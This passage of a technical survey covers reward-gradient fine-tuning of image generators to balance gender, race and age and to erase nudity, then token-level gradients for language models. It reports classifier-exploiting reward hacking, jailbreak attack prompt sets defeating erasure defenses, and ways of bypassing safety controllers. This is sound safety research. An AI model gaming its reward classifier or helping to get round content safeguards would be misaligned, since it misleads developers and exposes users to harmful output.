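A gender bias of 0.67 corresponds to an average split of about 84 to 16 within an occupation, and 0.16 corresponds to 58 to 42. Part of the remaining bias is sampling error. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 for gender with 60 pictures per occupation, and about 0.06 for race with 80. The jointly trained model was therefore close to balanced on race.

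Balancing one attribute did not balance the other. Training for gender alone left race bias at 0.44, and training for race alone raised gender bias to 0.74. The joint run had less gender bias than the gender-only run, but it used a different classifier, larger batches and more updates, so joint training may not explain the difference.

The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because Shen and colleagues trained and tested with the same prompt template. Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites attention weights with a formula, used its own 37 occupations and shorter templates. The failure of debiasVL, which removes gender directions from the text embedding, also depended on the prompt's wording. Trained on the same 1,000 occupations, it lowered gender bias from 0.61 to 0.38 with the prompt "A photo of a {occupation}." but raised it from 0.67 to 0.98 with the longer template.

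The jointly trained model's improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts, although race bias fell much less on captions with new styles and settings than on pictures of several people:

| Test prompts | Gender bias before | Gender bias after | Race bias before | Race bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 captions with new styles and settings | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Two people, all faces counted | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
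| Three people, all faces counted | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The captions included "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." and "portrait of a flamenco dancer", where gender bias fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. When asked for a painting of a woman, the model still drew women and showed more Asian women than before, but no more Black or Indian women. Broader training data may help. In another run, Shen and colleagues added sports, personal descriptions and 150 styled captions to the training prompts. On 19 new styled captions, race bias fell from 0.37 to 0.19, but the model seemed more likely to blend male and female features in one face.

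The method can also be used to target unequal shares. With a target of 25% older people, the average share rose only from 20.2% to 24.8%, but its standard deviation across occupations fell from 26 points to 9. The original model, for example, had drawn every senator as old. Shen and colleagues applied the age target within each gender and racial group, because otherwise the model could have met all the targets with young white women and old Black men.

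These results depend on the classifiers' categories. Gender is labeled as binary, and race is divided into four broad groups because classifiers confused some of the face dataset's finer categories. Shen and colleagues warn that defining groups by faces may marginalize people with unusual facial features.

### Which weights to train

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a U-Net, the network that removes the noise. Shen and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with different parts of the model:

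| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity to the original pictures (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

On these measures, the U-Net is a better single part to adjust than the text encoder, because it reduced bias slightly more and changed the pictures least. But some of its faces had damaged skin texture, and others still looked like the original gender to a person even though the classifier labeled them as the opposite. The high similarity to the original pictures may therefore be a warning sign, since a portrait should change visibly when its subject changes from a man to a woman.

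These bias scores came from a different classifier than the one used in training, but it did not detect the problem. A second classifier trained for the same task can evidently share the first one's weaknesses. The lead author documented the mismatch by looking through sample pictures and marking the disagreements. The paper does not report how often they occurred, so it is unclear how much of the U-Net's improvement was false.

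Shen and colleagues recommend training the prompt or the text encoder first, which limits what the optimizer can do. The text encoder produces the same vectors for a prompt at every sampling step and for every starting noise, so training it can change what the U-Net draws but cannot add a pattern to particular pixels. Training achieves balance by moving the prompt's vectors to a point where some starting noises lead to women and others to men.

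### Later tests, alternatives and criticism

Two later papers retested the method and confirmed a large reduction in bias, though both found that their own methods worked better. In *FairGen*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how far the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was from the target distribution. Fine-tuning with Shen and colleagues' method lowered that distance from 0.424 to 0.165 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.220 for race, while FairGen lowered it to 0.003 and 0.095. FairGen trains a separate adapter for each group and picks one at random for each picture, so the software sets the proportions directly and the model does not have to learn them.

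*LightFair* (2025) tested six occupations, including nurse and CEO, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Shen and colleagues' method lowered gender bias from 0.73 to 0.38 and race bias from 0.54 to 0.20. LightFair reached 0.30 and 0.18, but these leads are small given that the gender scores varied by 0.07 to 0.08 between repetitions. The paper reports that fine-tuning widened the quality gap between pictures of men and women from 1.90 to 2.31, but the first figure has an uncertainty of 0.67, so the change could be due to chance.

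LightFair supports training the language side. It moves the text embedding until it is equally far from the average embeddings of male and female pictures. This avoids the gradient problem because it doesn't require differentiating any sampling steps, and LightFair reports a quarter of the training burden. Thirty people rated the fairness of the pictures on a five-point scale. The original model scored 1.9, Shen and colleagues' method 3.2 and LightFair 4.3, but the raters' agreement was low.

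LightFair's results also suggest that gender is decided before the late sampling steps. The method uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of sampling, then switches to the retrained one. Switching much later left the bias near its original level because the facial features had already formed. A gradient from the last steps alone could therefore change gender only through the weights those steps share with earlier ones.

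The advice to train the text encoder may not suit newer models. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer processes text and image together. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced stereotypes in these models to a few layers. The middle ones draw the stereotype from the prompt, and the late ones spread it through the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the text alone can miss bias that forms in these layers, so they steer the layers during sampling instead. In LightFair's test on a transformer-based model, gender bias fell only from 0.33 to 0.29, which fits this concern. However, Shen and colleagues' loss is computed on finished pictures, so it could in principle train a text encoder to compensate for bias in the transformer's layers.

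Policy gradients offer a way to train the image layers without differentiating through the sampler. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, reward each picture according to how rare its group is in the batch:

$$r_k = \log\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures and $N_k$ is the number in group $k$. If one of six doctors is a woman, her picture receives $+1.61$ and each man's receives $-1.61$. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised a combined fairness score for gender, age and race from 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect balance. The score covers neutral prompts and prompts with loaded words such as "professional" and "poor".

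To check for reward hacking, the HoloFair team showed that this score rose along with the training reward. But both numbers come from the same classifiers, so the check would miss faces that change only in how the classifiers label them. This is a concern because the method trains the image network, where Shen and colleagues saw this failure.

HoloFair and LightFair both inaccurately describe Shen and colleagues' method as fine-tuning on balanced data. The generator trains on its own pictures, and the outside face datasets only train the classifiers and supply real faces for comparison. The objection to the amount of compute it needs is stronger, since the gender experiment used 10,000 updates of 24 portraits each and took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

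Other researchers have reused the method or pursued its goal. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adopts its CLIP and DINO loss while balancing several attributes at once. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) includes the method among its five baselines. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) also aims for a user-chosen distribution, but for models that can't be fine-tuned because their weights are closed.

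None of these experiments tests whether the balance survives further training. The closest evidence comes from *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), which studied models balanced by editing their weights. All four kinds of later fine-tuning weakened the gender balancing across six professions. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, weakened it least, shifting the gender measure by an average of 0.057. Full fine-tuning shifted the measure by 0.20 for CEOs and farmers.

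## Removing unsafe content from image generators

A detector can score each picture for nudity separately, so the reward gradients from the earlier sections apply directly. The first demonstrations removed ordinary objects. Clark and colleagues removed the people from a farmers' market scene by penalizing both the detector's scores and the areas of its bounding boxes. Maximizing the scores instead added strawberries to a bowl of fruit. Prabhudesai and colleagues used AlignProp to remove books, although it performed poorly at this in a later comparison by Wu and colleagues. These demonstrations don't show whether an unfamiliar or hostile prompt would bring the object back, which is the main concern with nudity.

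Most later work on unsafe content avoids differentiating the sampling chain, even when it scores finished pictures.

### Erasure one step at a time

ESD, a concept-erasure method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the network's predictions directly. Let $c$ be the prompt to erase, such as "nudity", and let $\varnothing$ be an empty prompt. The frozen original model supplies a target for the noise prediction:

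$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The term in brackets is the change that the word "nudity" makes to the prediction, and the target shifts the unprompted prediction in the opposite direction. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then at $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$.

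Each update runs the sampler only as far as a randomly chosen noise level, then trains the network on that one state. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) call this inefficient because each partial run yields only one training signal.

The loss does not use finished images, so there is no classifier to exploit, and the software differentiates only one network call. But the loss also does not measure whether finished images contain nudity. It could reach zero for the prompt "nudity" while the model still produced nude images for the running example, "a woman on a beach at sunset", which does not mention nudity.

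### EraseFlow: scoring a whole trajectory

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, argue that training on isolated noise levels ignores how uncertainty changes along the chain, since early steps can still lead to many different pictures and late steps are nearly settled. They take their loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. A generator meets that goal if all its chains satisfy a condition called trajectory balance:

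$$Z\,P_\theta(\tau\mid c) = R(x_0)\,Q(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole chain of states. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model takes these denoising steps given the prompt $c$, and $Q$ is the probability that the ordinary noising process follows the same chain in reverse. Each is a product of single-step probabilities, written $p_\theta$ and $q$ below. $R$ is the reward, and $Z$ is a single learned number that estimates the total reward over all chains.

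The reward could come from a classifier, but EraseFlow needs none. It assigns a constant reward $\beta$ to every chain that starts from a safe "anchor" prompt, such as "fully dressed", and zero to all others. An update works as follows:

1. The sampler generates a picture from the anchor prompt and stores the intermediate states $x^*_t$.
2. The software feeds these states to the network again, now with "nudity" as the prompt, and computes the probability of each recorded step.
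3. It takes logarithms of both sides of the balance condition and subtracts one from the other:

$$\delta = \log Z + \sum_t \log p_\theta(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c) - \log\beta - \sum_t \log q(x^*_t\mid x^*_{t-1})$$

4. The optimizer adjusts the weights and $Z$ to reduce $\delta^2$.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\delta^2 = 2\delta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t, c)$$

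The stored states are constants, as in a policy gradient, so no Jacobian connects one step to another. The rest of the trajectory affects a step's gradient only through $\delta$, a scalar that multiplies every term. While $\delta$ is negative, each update makes the safe chain more probable under the unsafe prompt.

A constant reward works here because the states come from one prompt and the training applies to another. In a group-based policy gradient, it would be useless because every picture's advantage would be zero.

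Kusumba and colleagues prove that the method erases the concept completely under ideal conditions. If the loss reaches zero and the original model satisfies trajectory balance for the anchor prompt, the trained model's pictures for "nudity" have the same distribution as the original model's pictures for "fully dressed". The guarantee covers only the erased prompt. The beach prompt needs a separate test, because whether it also becomes safe depends on how far the change spreads through the shared weights.

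In practice, the sum covers only 20 of the 50 steps, ten from the first 40 and all of the last ten. Peak memory was still 42 GB, compared with 12 GB for ESD. Computing $\delta$ first and then differentiating the steps one at a time could probably reduce this, but the steps would have to be run twice.

### Evidence for the trajectory loss

Kusumba and colleagues compared this loss with a per-step version, called detailed balance, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity according to NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. I2P contains prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and the other two sets contain attack prompts.

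| Loss | I2P | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step balance with a reward model | 8.3 | 6.39 | 14.1 |
| Trajectory balance with a reward model | 2.1 | 2.53 | 1.7 |
| Trajectory balance with a constant reward (EraseFlow) | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The per-step loss did much worse, and longer training with it became unstable and eventually ruined the model. Replacing the reward model with a constant made less difference. The last two rows differ by one picture on the 142 I2P prompts and by two on the 79 Ring-a-Bell prompts. The gap on the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, 17 pictures against 6, is more informative.

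The comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring a whole trajectory, because the per-step loss also needs a reward for unfinished images and a learned estimate of the future reward from each state. Errors in either could have caused the poor result.

Kusumba and colleagues also combined EraseFlow with two other defenses. SAFREE, which needs no training, filters unsafe concepts while the model generates a picture. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder to resist attack prompts. UDAtk is stronger than the other two attacks.

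| Method | I2P | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UDAtk | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.66 | 59.49 | 55.20 | 100 | – |
| ESD | 13.30 | 13.92 | 11.00 | 78.81 | 45 minutes |
| SAFREE | 21.83 | 22.78 | 37.80 | 85.59 | – |
| EraseFlow | 2.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 33.89 | 3 minutes |
| EraseFlow and SAFREE | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 24.57 | 3 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 16.94 | 24 hours |
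| EraseFlow and AdvUnlearn | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 24 hours |

EraseFlow alone nearly eliminated nudity on the first three sets, yet UDAtk still succeeded a third of the time. A developer who ran only the easier tests would have badly overestimated its robustness. Combining it with AdvUnlearn lowered UDAtk's success rate to 1.42%, but AdvUnlearn trains against the same kind of attack, so a different attack might succeed more often. The combination also made ordinary pictures less like real photographs, with an FID of 22.16, compared with 17.93 for EraseFlow alone and 18.92 for the original model.

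Erasing a small detail tests whether a method removes too much. ESD removed the Nike logo, the Coca-Cola logo and the wings of a Pegasus more thoroughly than EraseFlow did. But EraseFlow scored 76.0 to ESD's 59.4 on a measure that also counts what should have stayed.

### GEM: the trajectory loss as velocity matching

Grebe and colleagues argue that in flow models such as FLUX, EraseFlow's loss is approximately a set of separate per-step losses. For the deterministic samplers of these models, EraseFlow sets the $\log q$ terms to zero. In practice, $\log Z$ also stays below $\log\beta$ and $\delta$ stays negative. Reducing $\delta^2$ then always means raising the sum of log-probabilities, so the developer can maximize that sum directly. If each step is treated as a Gaussian of width $s_t$ around the network's Euler step, the loss becomes

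$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{h_t^2}{2s_t^2}\,\lVert v_\theta(x^*_t, c) - v^*_t \rVert^2$$

Here $v^*_t$ is the velocity the sampler followed under the anchor prompt. The network learns to produce the same velocity under the unsafe prompt, one step at a time. ESD uses the same kind of regression, but with different states and a different target.

They tested each simplification on FLUX.1-dev. T2I-RP is a set of prompts for pornographic images.

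| Loss | I2P | T2I-RP | Ring-a-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.20 | 51.60 | 63.86 |
| EraseFlow | 9.77 ± 0.79 | 36.66 ± 1.81 | 42.46 ± 3.72 |
| Without Z and β | 9.98 | 37.21 | 43.86 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 8.92 | 34.93 | 40.00 |
| Velocity matching | 8.49 | 36.32 | 44.91 |

All the simplified losses performed about as well as the original, with differences of less than twice EraseFlow's run-to-run variation. The shared factor $\delta$ therefore contributes little on FLUX. The result also makes it less likely that the per-step balance loss failed on Stable Diffusion merely because it worked one step at a time, since velocity matching also works one step at a time but requires no reward for unfinished pictures.

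GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues built on this result, trains on states from the unsafe prompt and uses two predictions from the frozen model. One comes from the anchor prompt $c^*$ and attracts the trained network's prediction, and the other comes from the unsafe prompt $c$ and repels it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert v_\theta(x_t,c) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t,c^*)\rVert - \lambda\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t,c)\rVert\big)$$

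For nudity, they set $\lambda = 1$, so the loss is zero once the prediction is at least as close to the safe velocity as to the unsafe one. They train only on the first ten steps of each chain, which they consider the most influential.

| Method | T2I-RP | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Basic prompts | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 51.60 | 63.86 | 27.40 | 47.43 | 77 | – |
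| ESD | 46.89 | 62.11 | 14.00 | 41.54 | 56 | 32:26 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 49.29 | 55.44 | 16.90 | 38.60 | 73 | 0:12 |
| EraseFlow | 36.66 | 42.46 | 6.70 | 17.28 | 42 | 15:58 |
| GEM | 19.63 | 28.77 | 1.70 | 16.17 | 10 | 3:27 |

GEM had the lowest rate on every set, but more than a quarter of the Ring-a-Bell prompts still produced nudity. These attack prompts were optimized against Stable Diffusion, and Grebe and colleagues say they did not test deliberate attempts to circumvent GEM. An attacker who targeted the edited FLUX model might succeed considerably more often.

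The side effects of erasing a concept depended on the target. When Grebe and colleagues erased Angela Merkel, three other politicians remained recognizable in 75% of GEM's pictures and 17% of EraseFlow's. When they erased the cartoon character Son Goku, other characters remained recognizable in 95% of pictures with Unified Concept Editing, which uses a simple formula, and 77% with GEM. Unified Concept Editing works well for a sharply defined character but poorly for nudity, where 73 of 100 pictures from basic prompts remained unsafe.

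### Rewards that preserve the rest of the picture

Policy gradients can train on finished pictures, but a reward for safety alone may favor an empty beach. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, address this by rewarding a match to a safer version of the prompt. Their reward model, HPSv2, converts texts and images into vectors, and they compute a safety direction $v$ from the average vector of unsafe descriptions to that of safe ones. For a prompt on the unsafe side, the reward is

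$$r = z_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{z_{\text{prompt}} + \alpha v}{\lVert z_{\text{prompt}} + \alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Other prompts keep the ordinary reward, with $\alpha = 0$. If a prompt asked for a nude woman on a beach, the shifted vector would still represent a woman on a beach, so a clothed woman should score better than empty sand. But the shift depends on the prompt's wording, so "A woman on a beach at sunset" would probably count as safe, and a nude picture would then lose points only for matching the prompt less well.

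Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 prompts that test composition. Training took about 72 GPU-hours. A second version, "unsafe anchor", penalizes unsafe content without using a positive description as a target.

| Model | Exposed body parts detected on I2P | Inappropriate pictures on I2P, all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 48.9% |
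| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.07% |
| Unsafe-anchor version | 15 | 33.43% |

The paper's abstract gives 15 detections and 18.07% together, but these results come from different models. The main model is the better choice if violence and self-harm matter as well as nudity. It was trained mostly to avoid nudity, but inappropriate pictures became less common in all seven categories. Its GenEval score also rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, though it had trained on similar prompts. When training used only nudity prompts, the score rose to 44.1%.

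Image quality may have suffered, since FID rose from 37.4 to 52.3, while Unified Concept Editing left it almost unchanged. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated pictures and consider FID a poor measure of visual quality. In a separate test, a harsher reward that simply penalized any resemblance to the unsafe prompt nearly eliminated nudity but raised FID from 91 to 167, compared with 99 for the steered reward.

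*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) splits the reward into two parts. The safety part is a classifier's score for "neutral" minus twice its score for "porn". For the other part, a captioning model describes the generated picture, a filter deletes words such as "nude" from the caption, and CLIP compares the picture with the filtered caption and with "a photo of person wearing cloth". Because plain policy-gradient training removed nudity slowly, Han and Li added a small trainable layer that processes the last four text tokens before the image network uses them.

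After 12 GPU-hours of training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced no nudity from the Ring-a-Bell or MMA-Diffusion prompts, and produced nudity from only one of the 272 P4D prompts. When it edited existing pictures of nude people, a task it had not trained on, 96% of the results were safe, compared with at most 29% for any of the five other erasure methods.

Used separately, the parts of the reward had roughly the effects their design suggests. After 50 epochs with only the safety reward, 96.1% of pictures generated from I2P's sexual prompts were safe, but pictures matched ordinary prompts less well. With only the alignment reward, 93.9% were safe, and the match to ordinary prompts was better preserved. The alignment reward is also partly a safety reward because it includes the description of a clothed person.

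Han and Li's method reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on the I2P benchmark from 810 to 38, and Kumar and colleagues' SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced it from 646 to 31. Both are reductions of about 95%. The starting counts differ even though both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the original model.

### Training on preferred pictures

Preference training learns from comparisons between pictures and needs no numerical reward. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied it with human judgments in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. They estimated that storing the whole chain of steps for each comparison would take more than 100 GB of memory. Their method, D3PO, therefore treats every step behind the preferred picture as better than the corresponding step behind the other one, and updates the steps separately. In a small safety experiment, they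 generated 1,000 pictures per epoch for ten epochs from suggestive prompts such as "provocative art". One person labeled the pictures and another checked the labels. The share of safe pictures rose during training, but it was measured on the training prompts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, automated the labels. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts and then rewrote each prompt without the harmful element. The image model drew both versions, which gave a safe picture $x^S$ and an unsafe one $x^U$ with similar content. If $\ell$ is the ordinary denoising error on a picture with added noise, the loss is

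$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^S) - \ell_{\text{base}}(x^S)) - (\ell_\theta(x^U) - \ell_{\text{base}}(x^U))\big]\Big)$$

Minimizing this loss makes the model better at denoising the safe picture than the unsafe one, relative to the original model. AlignGuard applies the loss with both prompts, so the model learns to produce the safe picture for the unsafe prompt and to keep producing it for the safe one. Each training update needs only single denoising calls, without running the sampler.

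Training on all the concepts at once worked less well, so Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each of seven categories, including violence and sexual content. To merge the adapters, they compared each neuron's responses to 100 unsafe prompts and took the neuron from the adapter where it responded most strongly on the most prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the merged adapter lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 7% on new prompts of the same kind, while a single adapter lowered it to 16%. On I2P, the merged adapter lowered the share from 36% to 11%.

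When a black image, in effect a refusal, replaced the paired safe picture as the preferred answer, 21% of pictures remained unsafe and FID was worse. A model can learn more from a similar safe picture than from a refusal because the safe and unsafe pictures differ mainly in the unsafe element.

### ESD's results in four papers

Four of these papers tested ESD on Ring-a-Bell prompts, which gives a rough check on how comparable their numbers are. The table shows the percentage of pictures each paper's detectors marked as unsafe.

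| Source | Base model | Original model | ESD | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumba and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59 | 14 | 0 |
| Han and Li | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67 | 43 | 12 |
| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 64 | 62 | 29 |

ESD's failure rate ranges from 14% to 62%, and even the two papers that used the same base model report very different rates. They used different selections of prompts, and AlignGuard's detectors also count violence and other harmful content. EraseFlow's 0% and AlignGuard's 12% therefore do not show which method is more robust. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, although in every case the researchers who ran the test had developed the winning method.

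### A controller beside a frozen generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small controller network to correct the generator's steps without changing its weights. The controller acts every five steps, for a total of nine times in a 50-step run. It receives summary statistics of the latent and of the noise prediction, and an estimate of how unsafe the finished picture will be. A small probe, trained to predict safety detectors' scores from one-step estimates of the picture, makes this estimate.

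The controller outputs a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which changes the noise prediction to

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - \kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits the correction. To find the direction $d_t$, the software runs the network once with the user's prompt and once with an unsafe prompt, and keeps only the components that both runs change in the same direction. Few components should meet this condition when the user's prompt is harmless, and the picture does not change when $a_t = 0$.

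Each action receives a reward for reducing the probe's estimate, minus penalties for intervening strongly and for moving the latent far from its original path. The final image receives another reward for safety, visual quality and matching the prompt. A policy gradient trains the controller on both rewards without differentiating through the generator.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures for three versions of Stable Diffusion (SD).

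| Method | Ordinary unsafe prompts: SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3.0 | Attack prompts: SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41 | 42 | 44 | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| SAFREE | 21 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Controller | 21 | 19 | 23 | 17 | 20 | 19 |

On ordinary unsafe prompts, the controller did about as well as SAFREE, which needs no training, and on attack prompts it did two to four points better. Its advantage was larger against attacks that interfered partway through generation. Depending on their timing, these attacks produced unsafe pictures 28% to 48% of the time with the controller and at least 51% of the time with every other defense. An attack aimed at the controller itself succeeded 35% of the time.

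Removing the step-by-step rewards raised the share of unsafe pictures on SD 1.5 from 19% to 31% on ordinary unsafe prompts and from 17% to 29% on attack prompts. A reward for the finished picture alone apparently gave too little guidance, even for a controller that makes only nine decisions. ForceForget and SafeDiffusion-R1 trained on final rewards alone, but they could change the generator's weights, whereas the controller can only adjust the strength of a fixed correction.

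A controller suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the generator without the controller, just as they can switch off a safety filter. Erasure is harder to bypass because it changes the weights, although fine-tuning can bring erased content back.

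## Language models: training signals through discrete tokens

A language model also generates its reply through a chain of sampling steps, but each step draws a token from a vocabulary, and no gradient can pass through the draw. A developer can train on the probabilities of the drawn tokens, as policy gradients do for denoising steps, or replace each draw with a differentiable mixture of tokens.

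### A draw from three tokens

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the vocabulary contains only "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well". The network computes a number called a logit for each token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A safe reply gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe reply gets 0. Replies that open with "Sorry" are always safe, those that open with "Sure" are never safe, and half of those that open with "Well" are safe, so the average rewards for the three openings are 1, 0 and 0.5. The average reward over all replies is 0.35.

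One way to draw from these probabilities is to add random noise $G_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each logit $z_i$ and pick the token with the largest sum:

$$k = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + G_i)$$

If the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, noise values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 give sums of −1.11, −0.39 and −1.40, so the model writes "Sure". The output stays the same until the logit of "Sorry" has risen by 0.72, after which the token changes to "Sorry" and the reward jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative of the reward is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so backpropagation provides no training signal, even though a higher logit for "Sorry" raises the average reward.

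The average reward does have a smooth derivative. For token $i$, with reward $r_i$ and average reward $\bar r$, it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A policy gradient estimates this quantity from draws that each reveal the reward of only one token.

### Passing a mixture of tokens

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation keeps the noise but replaces the hard choice with a weighted mixture:

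$$w_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+G_j)/\tau}}$$

With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the draw above becomes 26% "Sorry", 54% "Sure" and 20% "Well". The next network call and the reward model receive the three tokens' vectors averaged in these proportions. Every operation is differentiable. The table compares the gradients from this single draw, assuming that the reward of a mixture is the weighted average of the tokens' rewards.

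| Gradient for the logit of | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | +0.130 | −0.175 | +0.045 |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | +0.070 | −0.175 | +0.105 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | +0.168 | −0.195 | +0.027 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | +0.008 | −0.008 | +0.0002 |

The policy gradient reflects only that "Sure" did badly, so it raises the other two tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which favors "Well" over "Sorry". The relaxed gradient also uses the slope of the reward and ranks the tokens correctly.

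Lowering the temperature makes the mixture more like a real token, but the gradient then nearly vanishes in most draws and becomes very large in the few where two tokens almost tie. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier but moves the inputs further from real text. A reward model trained on whole tokens may give such a mixture a score that no real sentence would receive, and training can exploit this.

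The straight-through version avoids scoring mixtures. If $e_k$ is the vector that selects the drawn token, the software passes on

$$\hat w = e_k + w - \mathrm{sg}(w)$$

This has the value of the real token and the derivative of the mixture, like the connector in LeapAlign, and its gradient can have the same mismatch.

Either relaxation restores the Jacobians between steps, and with them the difficulties of backpropagating through the full chain. For a 300-token reply, the backward pass would run through 300 dependent network calls.

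### Reward gradients in discrete diffusion

Relaxation is more convenient in discrete diffusion models because the developer chooses the number of steps. A masked diffusion model starts from a sequence of blank positions and fills them in gradually, often several at a time. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRAKES, which applies Gumbel-softmax at every step and backpropagates the reward through the resulting chain. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ limits divergence from the original model. In theory, the best model under this objective produces the kind of distribution that Adjoint Matching targets, with the reward divided by $\alpha$.

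One experiment tested how many of the last generation steps to differentiate through when training a model to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Generating each sequence took 128 steps. A model trained on separate data predicted the activity, and an independent classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers should be. The last column shows how closely the sequences resemble highly active natural enhancers.

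| Steps differentiated | Predicted activity | Judged accessible | Correlation with natural enhancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| 25 | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.57 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| 75 | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.24 |

Wang, Uehara and colleagues chose a backward pass of 50 steps. They explain that a short pass cannot train the early steps effectively, while a long one takes more memory and is harder to optimize. The result with 75 steps fits this explanation. The result with 25 steps fits less well, because that model had the highest activity by both measures. Its sequences instead became less like natural ones, which looks more like over-optimization. Removing the divergence penalty had a similar effect, with an activity of 6.44 and a correlation of 0.31.

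The number of steps trained through mattered less for a protein model with 50 steps. The goal was a sequence that is stable and folds into a given shape. Training through 15, 25 and 35 steps gave success rates of 76.0%, 78.6% and 77.7%, compared with 34.4% for the original model. Without the penalty, every design had good predicted stability, but only 34% folded into the intended shape.

They also applied DRAKES to text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and a masked diffusion model with 130 million parameters. The model generated 20 tokens in 20 steps, and the backward pass covered five of those steps. A 20-step chain is much shorter than the one that produces a typical chatbot reply.

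*MDNS* (2025) questions whether the relaxation reaches the distribution predicted by theory. It used DRAKES to train a sampler for a small physics model, a 4 by 4 grid of magnetic spins, with gradients through all 32 steps. The reward rose, but the effective sample size, which measures how closely the samples match the target distribution, stayed low at temperatures of both 1 and 0.1. *MDNS* attributes this to the error of approximating discrete states with mixtures, but the experiment does not separate that error from the difficulty of a full-chain gradient. The experiment also tested learning a sampler rather than fine-tuning a pretrained model, where the paper says DRAKES may be useful.

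### Shallow safety alignment

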